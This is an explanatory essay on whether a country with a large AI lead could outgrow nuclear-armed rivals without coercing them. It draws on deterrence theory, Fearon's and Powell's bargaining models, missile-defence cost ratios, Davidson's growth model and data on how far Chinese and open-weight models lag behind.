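# Outgrowing nuclear rivals instead of coercing them after an AI lead

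## The argument for growing instead of threatening

A country that pulled far ahead of all others in artificial intelligence could become much richer and better armed than any of them. Much of the writing about such a lead deals with whether the country could use its AI to find, disable or shoot down its rivals' nuclear weapons. A few writers have suggested that it might not need to, because if its economy grew fast enough for long enough, its rivals could keep every warhead and still end up with a negligible share of the world's output and resources. *Outgrowing* means becoming that much larger than one's rivals without attacking or threatening them. The *AI leader* is the country or bloc with the most capable AI and the largest capacity to run it. A *nuclear rival* is a nuclear-armed state that competes with the AI leader and is falling behind it.

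The idea is attractive because it seems to avoid nuclear war altogether. Whether it does depends on what nuclear weapons can and cannot prevent.

### What a nuclear arsenal protects

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from doing something by convincing it that the attempt would fail or leave it worse off. Between nuclear powers it rests on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. That ability depends on how much of the force would survive, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation with a podcast on global risks. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China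 also move missiles around on large trucks. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that destroyed everything else could still lose its cities. In case an attack destroys the government, British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger a response if its leadership had been wiped out.

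A state with a secure second strike can refuse the demands of a much richer one. Winter-Levy, drawing on the deterrence theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the dispute and which will run the higher risk. In *nuclear brinkmanship*, a state deliberately raises the chance of nuclear war to make the other side give way. It need not promise to launch, since any move that makes escalation or an accident more likely puts pressure on both sides. This limits what even a much stronger state can demand. Its rival is most likely to run such risks if the demand is for territory or for something that would bring down the rival's government. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are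 far superior, but there are firm limits to what the United States can make Russia do.

Nuclear deterrence does not protect much beyond a state's own borders. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. They doubt, for the same reason, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They conclude that if deterrence survives artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), the country that loses the AI race can still defend its own territory but can no longer police the globe. Deterrence would not protect markets, allies, the oceans, space, or the future growth of any of them, so an AI leader that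 wanted to outgrow its rivals would expand there.

### The argument in four steps

Tom Davidson makes the economic case most fully in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. He starts with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious way to get one is military. Against a nuclear rival, that would mean destroying all its weapons at once, cutting the networks that carry its launch orders, or building missile defences that its surviving weapons could not penetrate. Any of these would have to work almost perfectly the first time, without a full rehearsal, and failure would bring the retaliation the attacker hoped to prevent. Davidson looks for a way to achieve dominance without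 aggression towards other countries or breaking international norms.

With the nuclear side filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI leader grows fast. AI systems and robots do the work, part of what they produce goes into making more AI systems and robots, and the economy doubles in years and later perhaps in months. Its rivals do not keep pace.
2. This growth breaks no border and makes no demand. A factory on the leader's own soil, or a mine on an asteroid that nobody owns, takes nothing that the rival holds.
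3. The rival therefore never has occasion to use its deterrent. A nuclear threat works against an act, such as an invasion or an ultimatum, and the leader commits no such act. Nor does any one month of growth look worth a nuclear war.
4. The rival ends up with its weapons but little else. It keeps its territory and its government, and its people may even be richer than before. But it commands a tiny fraction of the world's output and of whatever that output can buy.

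The researcher Carl Shulman made an earlier version of the argument in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He described how a vastly larger industrial base might break deterrence by force, with thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage the launchers. When the interviewer remarked that leaders might have fewer scruples about disarming an enemy without casualties, Shulman replied that they might have fewer still about "just outgrowing the rival". He had in mind a country with a one-year lead filling the oceans and space, which no state owns, with self-replicating machines. Its advantage in resources could then last indefinitely, even after every other country had caught up in technology.

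Davidson's own account for Forethought starts with a model in which growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, so that an early lead widens. It also considers unclaimed resources, above all the energy of the sun. The objection he finds most convincing is *technological diffusion*, the spread of technology from its developers to others by trade, copying or theft. He thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to prevent diffusion, and he calls the whole piece speculative. He explicitly leaves out the question of whether other countries would use military force to stop it. His analysis therefore supports the first step and part of the fourth, but does not defend the third, on which the danger of nuclear war depends.

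Most of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 blog post, is about breaking nuclear deterrence by force or manipulation. It concludes that the United States probably could not do this to China, which has AI of its own and could use each year of American uncertainty to strengthen its forces. The post also applies the idea of outgrowing a rival to Russia, which has a large and varied arsenal but "approximately zero ability to compete in AI". In its scenario, the United States and China cover their interiors with self-replicating factories, and their share of the world economy grows so sharply that Russia's oil and trade stop mattering much. Russia is left with the "binary and unreliable" influence of nuclear weapons, which can threaten a catastrophe but cannot buy machinery or attract allies. The post cites the collapse of the Soviet Union as the precedent. Smaller nuclear powers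 would fare worse because they depend more on others (North Korea relies on China for coal and food, for example) and could become vassals through economic obsolescence alone.

Russia's decline in this scenario requires no attack. But elsewhere the same post considers deniable attacks on a rival's industry and a series of small demands backed by growing military superiority. It ends by predicting that nuclear states without AI will fall to "a combination of advanced technology and industrial attrition". A leader that did these things would no longer be strictly outgrowing its rival. It would give its rival an act to deter, so the second and third steps would fail.

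### Three claims in one argument

The four steps conflate three claims: that the AI leader can outgrow its nuclear rivals, that the rivals will let it, and that they will be powerless once it has. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

The leader is more likely to outgrow its rivals if growth accelerates with size, if it can keep its technology from spreading, or if the first country to reach some new resource can take most of it. It is less likely to succeed if laggards copy new technology about as fast as the leader invents it, or if shortages of energy, materials or foreign suppliers hold the leader back. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma at RAND, offers a framework for distinguishing a temporary first-mover gain from a lead that reinforces itself.

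Whether rivals will let an AI leader outgrow them depends on what their governments fear. The best evidence that they will would be cases in which a nuclear-armed state knew it was falling far behind and accepted it. Evidence against this would include cases in which a state went to war, or came close, mainly because it expected a competitor to outgrow it, and signs that nuclear rivals treat an AI leader's industry as a future weapon.

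Rivals might have grounds to fear a leader's growth. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A leader could then quickly build what it needed for a disarming first strike, while states with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures. This forecast is contested. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect hiding and deception to keep most arsenals safe for a long time, at least if AI progress is gradual. But a rival that thinks today's factories could threaten its submarines in ten years will not see growth as harmless, even if the leader's intentions are peaceful.

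The first two claims are also in tension. Davidson's leader succeeds only by keeping its technology from spreading, and the most likely means he names is an extension of the export controls that the United States and its allies already place on AI chips. A country can grow without acting against anyone else, but if it withholds chips, machines and AI services from a particular rival, that rival will notice that it is the target. The more the leader relies on such restrictions to outgrow its rivals, the less its strategy resembles innocent growth.

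The claim about powerlessness depends on what one means by power. It would be stronger if nuclear states with shrinking economies lost their allies, their influence and eventually their freedom to choose their own policies, and weaker if small, poor nuclear states kept getting their way on what mattered most to them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the second pattern is the familiar one, because the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still cannot make it do much against its will.

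That reply is strong against Bostrom's "complete world domination", because a leader whose rival can still refuse it does not dominate the whole world. It is weaker against a more modest version of the claim. A rival could hold an absolute veto over what happens inside its borders and still have no say over the other 99 per cent of the economy, or over who settles the solar system. A government that cares mainly about its own survival might accept that outcome, but one that expects to shape the world, or doubts that its veto will last, might not.

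### Making the leader stop

A nuclear rival that objected to the leader's growth would have to make the leader stop something already under way. Schelling called this *compellence* and regarded it as generally harder than deterring an attack. A state can deter an invasion by announcing that it will retaliate and then waiting for the invader to move first. If the threat works, nothing happens. But to halt the leader's growth, the rival would have to act first. It would have to say what the leader should do (close factories, share chips, leave the Moon alone), set a date, and keep raising the danger until the leader complied. The leader would have to back down in public over the source of its prosperity, with no assurance that a second demand would not follow.

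This favours the leader in a test of resolve, though perhaps not by much, because the leader would be defending its wealth, while the rival might believe it was defending its existence and so be willing to take greater risks.

The rival would also have to decide how large the leader could grow before it carried out its threat. Schelling called a conspicuous line or number on which expectations converge without agreement a *focal point*. A border is one, because both sides notice when troops cross it, even if they have never discussed it. Growth has no such obvious threshold. If a rival can live with a leader that produces 59 per cent of the world's output, it is hard to see why it would fight a nuclear war over 60 per cent, and the leader would have reason to doubt any threat tied to such a figure.

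The vagueness is dangerous for the AI leader too. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nobody can easily predict when a coercive demand will become serious enough to bring a nuclear response, because that depends on a ruler's sense of regime survival, on domestic politics and on personal honour. A government might likewise absorb a great deal of decline and then react violently to a minor event. An AI leader that kept growing could not know how close it was to that reaction.

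The rival also might not know when it was about to lose its chance to act. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, which American and British weather aircraft detected by catching radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials at first refused to believe it. The arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, would leave no such trace. Industrial growth is easier to observe, since satellites can photograph factories and power stations, but the photographs would not show whether the rival could still catch up. The rival could watch the gap widen for years without any event marking the last good moment to act. Each year it waited, it would have less to bargain with, and it would still have no firm assurance about how the leader would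 later use its strength.

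## When a state in decline would risk nuclear war

A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Political scientists call this the *commitment problem*, and they were studying it in relation to armies and territory before modern AI. It also applies to a nuclear rival that cannot tell how an AI leader will use its strength. The commitment problem is one of their main explanations for *preventive war*, which a state starts because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. The theory also gives a rough threshold for how bad a decline has to look before fighting makes sense, and that threshold is very different when both sides have nuclear weapons.

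### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates this with two states that have to divide $100. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum in a war, but the war costs each of them $20, so fighting is worth $30 to either side, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. States may miss that range because they misjudge each other, since each has reason to bluff about its strength and resolve. But Fearon shows that they can also go to war when neither misjudges anything.

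Suppose state A is weak today and will be strong tomorrow. State B, which is still strong, would accept a settlement if it could count on keeping its share. But once A has grown, it can demand more, and B will have to agree because its chances in a war will be worse. A can promise moderation now, but no higher authority will hold it to the promise. In Fearon's account, B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

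Fearon's argument is a problem even for a peaceable AI leader, because it does not depend on greed or on doubts about motives. The leader may sincerely want nothing from its rival today and still be unable to guarantee what it will ask for in twenty years.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), turned this reasoning into a general condition. Two states divide a pie of size 1 in every period. B now stands for the value of all the pies, present and future, with later ones discounted by a factor δ. M₁(t) is what the rising state could secure for itself by fighting at time t, and M₂(t) is what the declining state could secure. To keep the peace, the rising state has to offer the decliner at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of today's pie. From tomorrow on, however, it will keep at least what it could then win by force, so it can credibly promise only the remainder, B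 − M₁(t+1). If today's pie plus the discounted remainder is worth less than M₂(t), the decliner fights. Rearranged, the condition for war is:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much the rising state's power grows from one period to the next, and the right side is how much war would destroy. War occurs when the left side is larger.

Suppose the rising state's chance of victory goes up only once, by Δ, war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. Powell's condition for war then simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d. The factor (1 − d) is there because the winner gets only what the war leaves intact. Without that factor, the condition becomes a rule of thumb that a declining state fights if it expects its share to fall by more than the fraction war would destroy. For example, a state that now holds half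 of what is at stake and expects to end up with a twentieth expects its share to fall by 0.45. That would justify a war that destroys 0.2 of the total, but not one that destroys 0.9. Powell's full condition is stricter. If war destroys half or more of what is at stake, no decline can justify it, because Δ would have to be greater than 1.

A nuclear exchange between two states with second-strike capability is surely closer to 0.9 than to 0.2, so the theory at first supports the idea that a leader could outgrow its rivals in peace. Peter Schram likewise assumes in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent able to retaliate unless its own existence was threatened.

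Speed and history both weaken that support. Powell's condition concerns large and *rapid* shifts. If a decline takes two generations, the rising state has decades to compensate the decliner, and much of the loss falls on later generations, whom today's rulers may not worry about very much. An economy that doubled every year could compress the same decline into one ruler's time in office. As for history, Dale Copeland, in a book in the Cornell Studies in Security Affairs series, argues that a rising state has good reason to wait, since it can get what it wants more easily later, and that declining powers brought on the major wars before 1900. He adds that the side that foresaw its own decline also began the key crises of the early Cold War, when both superpowers were acquiring nuclear weapons. None of those crises ended in nuclear war, but they were dangerous because governments took steps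 that might have led to one.

### Buying a chance of war

In nuclear brinkmanship, the rival runs a risk of war instead of starting one, and this can be worth doing even when war is not. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. Powell's formula for resolve amounts to V/(V + C), where V is what the state gains by prevailing instead of giving in, and C is how much worse catastrophe would be for the state than giving in.

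That is the limit for a state which is certain to get its way if it holds on. An AI leader might not yield, so the sum needs one more term, the chance q that the leader gives way if no catastrophe happens first. With r as the risk of catastrophe, the threat pays if

(1 − r)qV > rC

A state in decline would risk nuclear war if (1 − r)qV > rC, where r is the chance of catastrophe, q is the chance that the leader yields if catastrophe is avoided, V is the gain if the leader yields, and C is the cost of catastrophe. The state would therefore accept a risk of up to qV/(qV + C).

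Let C be 1, so that catastrophe is as bad for the rival as losing everything in dispute, and let q be 0.5. If the rival stands to save the 0.45 of the earlier example, it is worth running a risk of up to about 18 per cent. So a government that would never start a war in which it would lose 0.9 might still accept nearly a one-in-five chance of a war in which it would lose 1. If the rival stands to save only 0.05, the highest risk worth running is about 2 per cent.

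These figures are only illustrations, but they show that the danger depends more on what a rival fears the leader will do later than on how big the leader gets. Suppose two rivals each watch the same AI leader grow to 100 times their own size. The first expects the leader eventually to neutralise its arsenal, choose its government and settle every dispute on the leader's terms. The second expects to keep its borders, its rulers and a rising standard of living, and to lose only influence over places it never controlled. The first rival has perhaps nine times as much to save by stopping the leader's growth. The leader's size matters mainly because it makes the first rival's expectation easier to believe.

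Powell's results suggest that real crises would usually stop well short of these ceilings. He treats brinkmanship as an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. Both sides run the risk reached when the first drops out, and neither knows the other's limit. In his main example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. That may look tolerable for one crisis, but growth continues after the crisis ends, and ten crises at that level would add up to a 14 per cent chance of disaster.

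Powell also finds that if both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute side backs down at once and there is no crisis. The dangerous disputes are those where each side believes it cares more. A leading state defending its wealth and a rival defending its existence might both believe this.

The brinkmanship inequality does not include the leading state's military strength, partly because of how such models are built. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, points out that standard accounts give the military balance almost no role, largely by assumption, although leaders in some real crises seem to have traded power against risk. Schram's model shows one way strength could matter. He assumes that a conventional war between nuclear powers becomes more likely to turn nuclear the longer it lasts, and that lopsided wars end sooner. If his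 two basic rates (for nuclear accidents and for a conventional finish) are equal, a war between evenly matched sides has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 95 per cent chance of winning, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. A leading state with overwhelming conventional forces might therefore take less seriously a rival's threat to start a limited war and let it drag on. But this only holds for disputes that neither side considers existential. A rival that was losing quickly and feared for its survival would have a reason to use nuclear weapons deliberately.

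Governments also don't reliably make this calculation. McDermott, in *International Security*, stresses that leaders differ in risk tolerance and emotional self-control, and that this affects how they behave on the brink of war. The inequality describes a calm government trying to maximise its expected payoff. A frightened or humiliated government could take far greater risks for the same stakes, and a cautious one far smaller risks.

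### How growth alone could weaken a deterrent

A rival has most to fear if the leader's growth will eventually deprive it of its second-strike capability. That worry could arise even if the leader threatened no one, because a very large economy can afford things that are far too expensive for a state of ordinary size.

The usual measure is the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side must spend to neutralise a weapon with what the other side spent to add it. In his AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. Between economies of equal size, the side that relies on defence soon runs out of money. But if the leader's economy is 100 times the size of its rival's, and the rival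 spends 1 per cent of its output on new missiles, the leader can counter all of them for 0.1 per cent of its own. If the rival spent 10 per cent, the leader would need to spend only 1 per cent. By this arithmetic, the two sides spend equal shares of their output when the leader's economy is ten times the size of its rival's, matching the cost ratio, and the leader spends the smaller share once its economy is larger than that.

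Pimpale also expects a lead in AI to change the relative prices of interceptors and missiles. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, a leader with an economy 100 times larger could offset a rival that spends 1 per cent of its output on missiles by spending 0.001 per cent of its own on interceptors.

By this calculation, though, the United States could already afford a shield against Russia's arsenal, because its economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, which is past the break-even point for a ratio of ten. It still has no such shield, so money has evidently not been the only obstacle. Interceptors also can't stop a weapon that isn't delivered by missile, so a rival that saw a shield going up could shift its spending to whatever the shield did not cover. And the defence would have to be almost perfect. McGeorge Bundy, a former American national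 security adviser whom Powell quotes, thought a decision that led to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". A shield that stopped 99 of every 100 warheads would still let through ten out of a thousand.

A leader could not build defences on this scale in secret either. The rival would see them going up, perhaps years before they worked, and could enlarge its arsenal, try to slow the leader's AI programme, or propose a treaty. Pimpale doubts that any of these would work for long against a leader with much cheaper production. Enlarging the arsenal would help at first, but the leader's lower costs would eventually offset it, and a leader has little reason to sign a treaty that benefits only the other side. Still, the rival would know what was coming for a long period in which it could retaliate.

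That period is probably the most dangerous part of the process. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that itself confers military strength. One state takes a little at a time, and the other always gives way because no single loss changes the odds enough to be worth a war. Fighting breaks out only if one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, shifts the odds abruptly, and if war is very destructive, the shift has to be large. Ordinary economic growth resembles the small gains. A missile shield that is about to start working looks much more like the mountain pass, and it gives the rival a visible deadline, which growth alone does not. Schram notes that a state about to lose its second-strike capability might take dramatic, escalatory steps to preserve it.

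A mediocre missile defence could be dangerous in a different way. Powell concluded in 2003 that an American system, unless extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because the country would press harder in crises. He argued that even a government that judged its defences correctly would rationally accept more confrontations.

Powell's 2006 article describes a second route to war, which requires no sudden shift of power. A state may be able to deter its adversary indefinitely but find this so expensive that it prefers to try to eliminate the threat, a possibility President Eisenhower raised in a 1953 letter about the Soviet Union. If the costs of being on the defensive are negligible, at least one side prefers war whenever fighting would cost less than the two sides' combined spending on deterrence. That condition is very hard to meet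 when both sides have nuclear weapons. But if a rival's economy stood still while the leader's sensors and interceptors multiplied, the rival would have to spend a growing share of its income to keep its threat of retaliation credible. Its government would be more likely to seek a crisis that might end the race than to launch a war.

### Falling behind in an AI takeoff

Owen Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's framework to AI in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024). By a takeoff he means a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, so that technology of all kinds, including military technology, advances much faster than before. He begins by supposing that we have no idea which way a takeoff would push the yearly risk of nuclear war. We might then think a tenfold rise as likely as a tenfold fall. Because the present risk seems fairly low, the benefit of a fall would be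 small compared with the harm of a rise, which could be catastrophic. Averaged over the two cases, the risk would be about five times what it is now.

His main reason for expecting a rise is the commitment problem. States mostly keep their word today because they will have to deal with each other again and can expect punishment if they break an important rule. An actor that got far enough ahead might take effective control of the world, and then nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. Other states would therefore have little reason to trust those promises, even if they were sincere. Foreseeing this, the side that was behind "might think they had no better option than starting a war" before the leader took control.

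Cotton-Barratt calls this *fundamental instability*, a situation in which there is no peaceful outcome that everyone has an interest in maintaining. He distinguishes it from a *failure to navigate*, where such an outcome exists but governments miss it. They might not understand how fast the situation is changing, or might hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. A rapid takeoff makes such a failure more likely too. Each side would know less about what the other had just invented, so their estimates of strength would diverge, and a government might go to war because it wrongly believed a lead was insurmountable. Dictators who expect AI to let them rule without anyone's support would have less reason to care that nuclear war is unpopular. National pride could rule out bargains that would leave people on both sides better off.

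This is a serious objection to the claim that rivals would do nothing while a leader outgrew them, but it applies to some kinds of growth more than others. The rival in Cotton-Barratt's worst case fears total disempowerment by a leader it can no longer hurt. If its weapons still worked, it could punish a broken promise, and much of the reasoning would not apply. He also says he has little confidence in any particular estimate of the absolute risk.

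He thinks failure to navigate is the easier danger to reduce. He proposes working out early how to share the *power* that AI brings as well as its benefits, since many people and institutions value power for its own sake. A rival that received a generous income from the leader but had no say in anything might not be satisfied. Fearon had noticed similar reasoning in the old practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. A rising state can have a selfish reason to give away part of its new strength, or to promise limits on its lead, if that removes the motive for attacking it.

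### If the weapons survive

Some theorists would say that nearly all of this worry is misplaced. Stephen Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* describes the nuclear revolution view, which holds that a state with a secure second strike can defend its independence without matching its opponents' forces, because it can always make an aggressor's losses exceed its gains. Kenneth Waltz took this view furthest. His *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990) calls nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace", and The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes him as holding that "force comparisons are irrelevant" where no state can confidently launch a disarming attack. On this view, a small arsenal deters as well as a large one and also cancels an opponent's conventional superiority, since an attacker always risks a nuclear reply.

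In Powell's terms, Waltz's claim is that an opponent's growth barely changes M₂, what the declining state can secure for itself. The leader may become ten or a thousand times richer without being able to take what its rival cares about most. If so, the left side of Powell's condition stays close to zero, V in the brinkmanship inequality is small, and the rival has no good reason to risk anything. A government that believed Waltz could let its share of the world economy become negligible without worrying much about its security.

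The view depends on whether the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, and the rival has to judge this for the future as well as the present. The leader's size hardly matters to the rival's safety if the rival expects its weapons to survive. Otherwise, each year of the leader's growth brings the rival closer to losing its deterrent.

Waltz's argument is about security, but states want other things too. According to E-International Relations, he never believed that nuclear weapons turn weak states into great powers or remove the pressure on states to balance against a stronger one. So even a rival that felt perfectly safe could have a motive to resist the leader's growth, though probably by means far short of nuclear war.

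## A model of one country outgrowing the world

How strongly a rival would want to resist the leader's growth depends partly on how far and how quickly the leader could pull ahead. In the model that opens Davidson's essay for Forethought, the leader ends up producing more than 99 per cent of world output. The model relies on *superexponential growth*, in which the growth rate rises over time, so output doubles faster and faster.

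### Why a lead would widen

In recent history growth has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and still will be in a century if both keep growing at the same rate. Growth stays near that pace partly because output can't be reinvested in more workers. A firm can spend its profits on a second machine, but one worker with two machines seldom produces twice as much as with one, and a new worker takes about twenty years to raise.

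Machines that could do all mental and physical labour would remove that limit. A factory could turn its output into more robots and more computers to run AI, which would add workers as well as equipment. Twice as many machines could produce about twice as much. That alone would make growth fast but steady. Growth would speed up because some of the new workers would do research, so each generation of machines would take less time to build the next, and the larger output would support even more research.

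Davidson draws his graphs with a hyperbolic equation that has this property:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is the time in years, and k is the constant that relates size to growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts at size 2 and its rival at size 1. They initially grow at 2 per cent and 1 per cent a year. By t = 45 the leader has reached 20 and the rival about 1.8, a ratio of about 11. By t = 49 the leader has reached 100 and the rival just under 2, a ratio of 51.

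The formula gives the leader infinite output at t = 50, so it can only describe growth before technology or raw materials reach their limits. The ratio rises only from 2 to 3 in the first 25 years. Most of a nuclear rival's relative decline comes in a few years at the end, and Powell's condition for war requires such a rapid shift.

The same result looks less strange if the lead is measured in years. A country whose economy is two-thirds the size of the leader's is about 14 years behind at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both follow the same path, it stays 14 years behind. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. If growth instead levelled off at 18 per cent a year, doubling output about every four years, the same lead would make the leader's economy only ten times as large.

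So the speed at which automated industry could double is crucial. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and he thinks the doubling time could fall to weeks as technology approaches its limits. Both figures are informed guesses, since nobody has built the machines involved.

Most economists expect no such acceleration, as Davidson acknowledges. One common reason is that automation leaves bottlenecks. If people still had to do a tenth of the work in every product, and nothing could replace them, even unlimited free machines could raise output no more than tenfold. Regulation, slow construction, scarce energy and a preference for human service could keep such bottlenecks in place for decades, and research may get harder as the easier discoveries run out. Davidson rules out the labour bottleneck by assuming that machines do *all* the work,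 so someone who doubts that assumption has little reason to accept the curve.

### Trade and the need for half the world

The equation treats each country as if it grew entirely from its own inputs. Countries that trade share inputs and inventions, so the equation is better applied to trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone while everyone else had the same technology and kept trading, the others would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs over half of world output at the start. It could then stop trading with the rest and still increase its lead, which would also give it more leverage in trade negotiations.

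He doubts that a country with 25 per cent could bargain for more than half. If the talks failed, its share would shrink towards zero, so it would have little to threaten with. Keeping everyone's share the same would also be an obvious, fair-looking deal.

The threshold of half applies only if technology is equal. A country with 25 per cent could outgrow the other 75 per cent if its k were more than three times theirs. A large lead in AI might raise its k that much, but only while the others lacked similar AI.

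Davidson thinks the AI leader could plausibly pass half of world output anyway. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. This works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, since eight times a 25 per cent share would be 200 per cent. The United States now produces one unit for every three produced elsewhere, and multiplying its output by eight gives a ratio of 8 to 3, or 73 per cent of the total. China, starting from 1 to 4, would reach two-thirds. For Britain the two methods give nearly the same result, because its share was so small.

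The British case is weak evidence about AI. The eightfold rise runs from 1500 to 1900, starting more than two centuries before steam-powered factories, so it probably overstates the effect of industrialisation. Britain also never came close to producing half of world output. But the United States would need only a threefold rise to go from a 1-to-3 ratio with the rest of the world to an even split, so the claim that it could pass half is much safer than the 70 per cent figure.

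An alliance could reach a majority of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States produces 25 per cent of the total, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. Together they produce 50.5 per cent, a bare majority. Without the European Union, the share would be about 35 per cent.

### Suppliers the leader cannot replace

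No country makes everything it needs to grow. Advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on the manufacturing skill of TSMC in Taiwan. A leader that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what these firms know. Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that the leader could withstand this. He imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its majority of world output, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, or a deal in which the suppliers keep selling because they know the leader could survive a break.

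This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output. If its output fell to a third of its previous level and everyone else's fell to a half, each side would produce 20 per cent of the original world total, and the leader would no longer be ahead.

Suppliers might also benefit from waiting. In the comments on his essay, Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse poor terms from the first company to build superhuman AI, hold out for six months and then deal with the runner-up. A reader answered that such an AI could get round ASML by buying the company, hiring away its staff or stealing its data. Davidson thought theft unlikely to work, because chip firms keep their most valuable knowledge offline or in people's heads, and he expected rebuilding ASML from its suppliers' parts to take many months. A leader only months ahead could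 not easily accept that delay.

### Why technology spreads

Davidson has no such ready answer to technological diffusion. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader has to make for itself, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. AI already spreads in this way. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train their own AI on its outputs, and those who buy a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

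The leader's own companies would spread its technology because it would be profitable. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American firms competing to sell AI that tells German workers how to make robots in German factories. Those robots, and any robots they built, would be in Germany. Each sale would make both firms richer, but it would also teach the rest of the world something about the technology, and the buyer wouldn't pay for that benefit. To outgrow the world, the American government would have to ban such sales or find a way to charge for the knowledge they spread, and either policy would make Americans poorer in the short run.

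He doubts that the United States as it is now would make that effort, partly because shutting out other democracies would offend many Americans. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI systems might make the effort, and an American-led bloc might too if it wanted to exclude only authoritarian countries.

### How far behind the followers are

Chinese AI is the best current test of such a blockade because China is a nuclear rival already under American chip controls. Many Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them.

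In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match the scores of proprietary models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. It also finds that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

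Public tests may make followers look closer to the leader than they are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. On a well-known public set of programming tasks, DeepSeek's model scored 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On an unpublished set, the scores were 44 and 78.

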